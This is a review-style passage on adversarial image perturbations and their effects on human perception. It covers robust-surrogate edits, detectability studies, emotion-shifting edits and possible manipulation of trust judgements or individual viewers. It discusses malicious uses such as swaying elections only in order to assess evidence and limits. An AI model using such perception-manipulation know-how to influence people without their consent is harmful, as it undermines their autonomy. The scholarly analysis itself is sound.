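The successful pictures from robust surrogates belong in the last row, because the surrogate and most people put them in the same new category. If people's answers set the standard, these pictures are not adversarial examples for the surrogate, and a network that still labelled them "dog" would be wrong.

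### How small a change of length 30 is

Robust surrogates can be seen as efficient image editors. They change visible parts of an animal, and people then report the animal that the new parts suggest. Gaziv and colleagues stress how little the pictures change. In their main tests, the largest change allowed had an $\ell_2$ length of 30, while two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. People ignore random changes of length 30.

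Neither comparison shows that the picture still depicts the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry. These changes had lengths of only 19 and 22, and random changes of the same lengths were imperceptible. A person who sees the pineapple has not been fooled, because the picture now contains one.

A rough calculation shows why substitution can be so cheap. Squared differences add up over the pixels, so replacing a fraction $p$ of a photograph with unrelated content costs a length of about

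$$130\sqrt{p}$$

A change of length 30 can replace a fraction $p \approx 0.05$ of the picture, which is a patch of about 52 × 52 pixels in a 224-pixel picture and enough room for a small animal. Replacing an animal that fills half the picture would take a length of about 92, so for large animals the changes made with the surrogate must work by altering what is already there. This is a finding about human vision, because it means that a small part of the difference between two animals can decide which one people report.

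A better measure of distance would not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if pictures with the same human label were always closer together under some measure than pictures with different labels, anyone could use that measure to classify pictures perfectly, by giving each one the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

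In their 2025 work on monkey neurons, Gaziv and colleagues compared their perturbations with seven enhancements they had designed in Adobe Photoshop. Their model predicted that the enhancements would generally change the neurons' activity much less and cause larger side effects. But the perturbations had an advantage because the same model had guided them, and the enhancements were not designed to produce any particular pattern of activity. A skilled retoucher with a chosen target and the same limit on pixel changes would provide a more informative comparison.

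"Editing" describes the robust-model pictures better than "fooling" does. The 2018 pictures more plausibly fooled people, because most viewers who had more time identified the original object.

### Unnoticed changes, biased judgements and replaced percepts

A perturbation can go unnoticed, bias a person's judgement or make them see something different, and evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people could not detect perturbations of length 1, but nobody asked them what the pictures showed. People may also notice that a picture of a bird has been altered and still see a bird.

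*SCOOTER* measured only whether people notice the alterations. Its 346 participants rated photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one of six attacks, which changed colours or used diffusion models and had no pixel budget. Average ratings ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 for the real photographs and from −1.69 to −0.52 for the altered ones. The researchers had set 0.2 points as the largest gap between real and altered averages they would treat as negligible, and the least conspicuous attack had a gap of 1.1.

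These participants knew to look for alterations and had seen examples, so people scrolling through a feed would probably notice fewer. The attacks also had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have made the changes more visible than usual.

For each attack, the researchers then compared the ratings of individual pictures with how many of four other networks each picture fooled. The rank correlations lay between −0.16 and 0.08. One attack's correlation means little because 92 per cent of its pictures fooled none of the four networks, leaving hardly any variation to explain. But the correlations were also weak for attacks whose pictures varied much more in how well they transferred. A seventh attack, designed to transfer, fooled the target network with only 108 of 2,966 pictures, and people noticed those too. Success on other networks is therefore a poor predictor of whether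 people will notice an alteration.

*SCOOTER* also defines an adversarial example as a picture whose most common human label has not changed. This excludes a picture of a dog that people call a bird after it is altered, even if the change is subtle. The study did not ask people to label the pictures, so it could not check this condition. One of its attacks often produced practically a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

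In the paired comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues, the perturbations biased people's judgements without changing what they saw. In Elsayed and Mozer's example, people clearly see a vase of flowers in both pictures, but when asked which is more cat-like, they choose the one perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. Elsayed and Mozer suggest that weak signals in the brain can influence a choice without reaching awareness. Although the perturbation influences people, either choice is consistent with the picture showing a vase, so neither is a mistake, even by the 2018 rule.

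The pictures from robust surrogates come closest to making people see a different object. Still, a participant with nine buttons may press "bird" because it is the best available description of a strange-looking dog. Gaziv and colleagues also aimed some pictures at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and these show that intermediate cases exist. To distinguish a change in what people see from a best guess, researchers could let them study each picture for as long as they liked and either name it in their own words or answer "I can't tell". They could then ask whether the picture looked altered.

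### Trustworthy faces and emotional pictures

Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and so affect an election. They did not test this. Gaziv and colleagues similarly warn that knowledge of this kind could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent, though they also hope for benefits such as faster visual learning.

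Who is mistaken matters less for social judgements. No label gives the correct trustworthiness of a photographed face, and the harm would come from the shift in people's judgements, which an experimenter can measure by comparing ratings of the altered and unaltered photographs.

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have done this for trustworthiness with perturbations under a small pixel budget. Psychologists have long used models of people's ratings to make faces look more or less trustworthy, but they do it by visibly changing facial features. A robust network trained on such ratings would be an obvious surrogate. Gaziv and colleagues pushed photographs towards new animal categories by matching the average features of 60 examples. An attacker could try the same with 60 trustworthy-looking faces, but it is unknown whether this would work.

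The target may also be less stable than "dog" or "bird". The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes experiments in which researchers built AI models from people's ratings of faces. When people rated new faces, they largely agreed on physically evident traits such as femininity, but which faces looked trustworthy depended on what the person was being trusted to do.

Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) tested emotional judgements more closely in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 20,460 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness and emotional intensity, then used it to guide edits meant to make pictures emotionally neutral and calm. Two of the three editing methods altered only colour, contrast and similar properties, while the third used a diffusion model and could change the content.

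All three methods worked by the network's estimate, but when 56 people rated the pictures, the two low-level methods did not reliably reduce emotional intensity and made the pictures look worse. The diffusion edits brought pleasantness to the neutral midpoint and modestly reduced intensity, with no significant loss of quality. However, they changed what the pictures showed, making people look older, covering them with more clothing or changing their expressions, and sometimes altering their skin tone. The low-level methods applied global adjustments, so their failure doesn't show that an optimised pixel-by-pixel perturbation would also fail.

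Even the successful edits had no clear effect in a more realistic setting. Gebhardt and colleagues showed 182 people a social media feed with original, grey or diffusion-edited pictures. The edited pictures did not significantly change how people said they felt or how long they stayed. In an exploratory analysis of only the 171 people who left the feed before time ran out, those who had seen edited or grey pictures left earlier.

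*Barycentric Guidance* (2026) turns image editors into continuous controls for the emotion in a face. Participants compare two edits of the same face and say separately which better represents the target emotion, which looks more realistic and which better preserves the person's identity. The same questions would suit a test of small perturbations, with trustworthiness in place of emotion.

Political manipulation doesn't have to be subtle, however. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which fabricated videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checking did not fully undo the damage. Anyone who wants to harm a candidate can already use this tested method, which is much cruder than an adversarial perturbation.

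### Small average effects and control of one viewer

A small bias can matter when many people see a picture. If a million people each made one choice and 52 per cent chose in the direction of the perturbation, as with the faintest perturbations in the paired comparisons, that would be 20,000 more than an even split. But those participants had almost nothing else to go on, whereas a voter has other reasons to prefer a candidate. On the simple model of noisy impressions used earlier for naming pictures, the same shift would raise the rate of a choice that someone already makes 95 per cent of the time to only about 95.5 per cent.

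For a single viewer, a 52 per cent bias is close to useless. An attacker could not even easily tell whether it was working. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the attacker would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} = 4{,}900$$

choices from that person.

The 60 per cent success rate for robust surrogates is much closer to control, but is also an average over people and pictures. It could mean that 60 per cent of the pictures work on everybody, or that every picture works on 60 per cent of people. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from at least two people per picture, which is too few to tell these cases apart, and they list which effects all people share as an open question.

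Attempts to influence particular people have relied on their own earlier answers. Wei and colleagues used a few hundred answers from each person to modestly influence how that person read digits that were already ambiguous. *MindPilot* (2026) used continuous feedback instead. Ten people rated how sad or happy each picture made them feel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system used each person's ratings to choose what to generate next. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The system could show entirely different pictures, so this result is weak evidence of what a small change to one fixed photograph could do to a viewer who gives no feedback.
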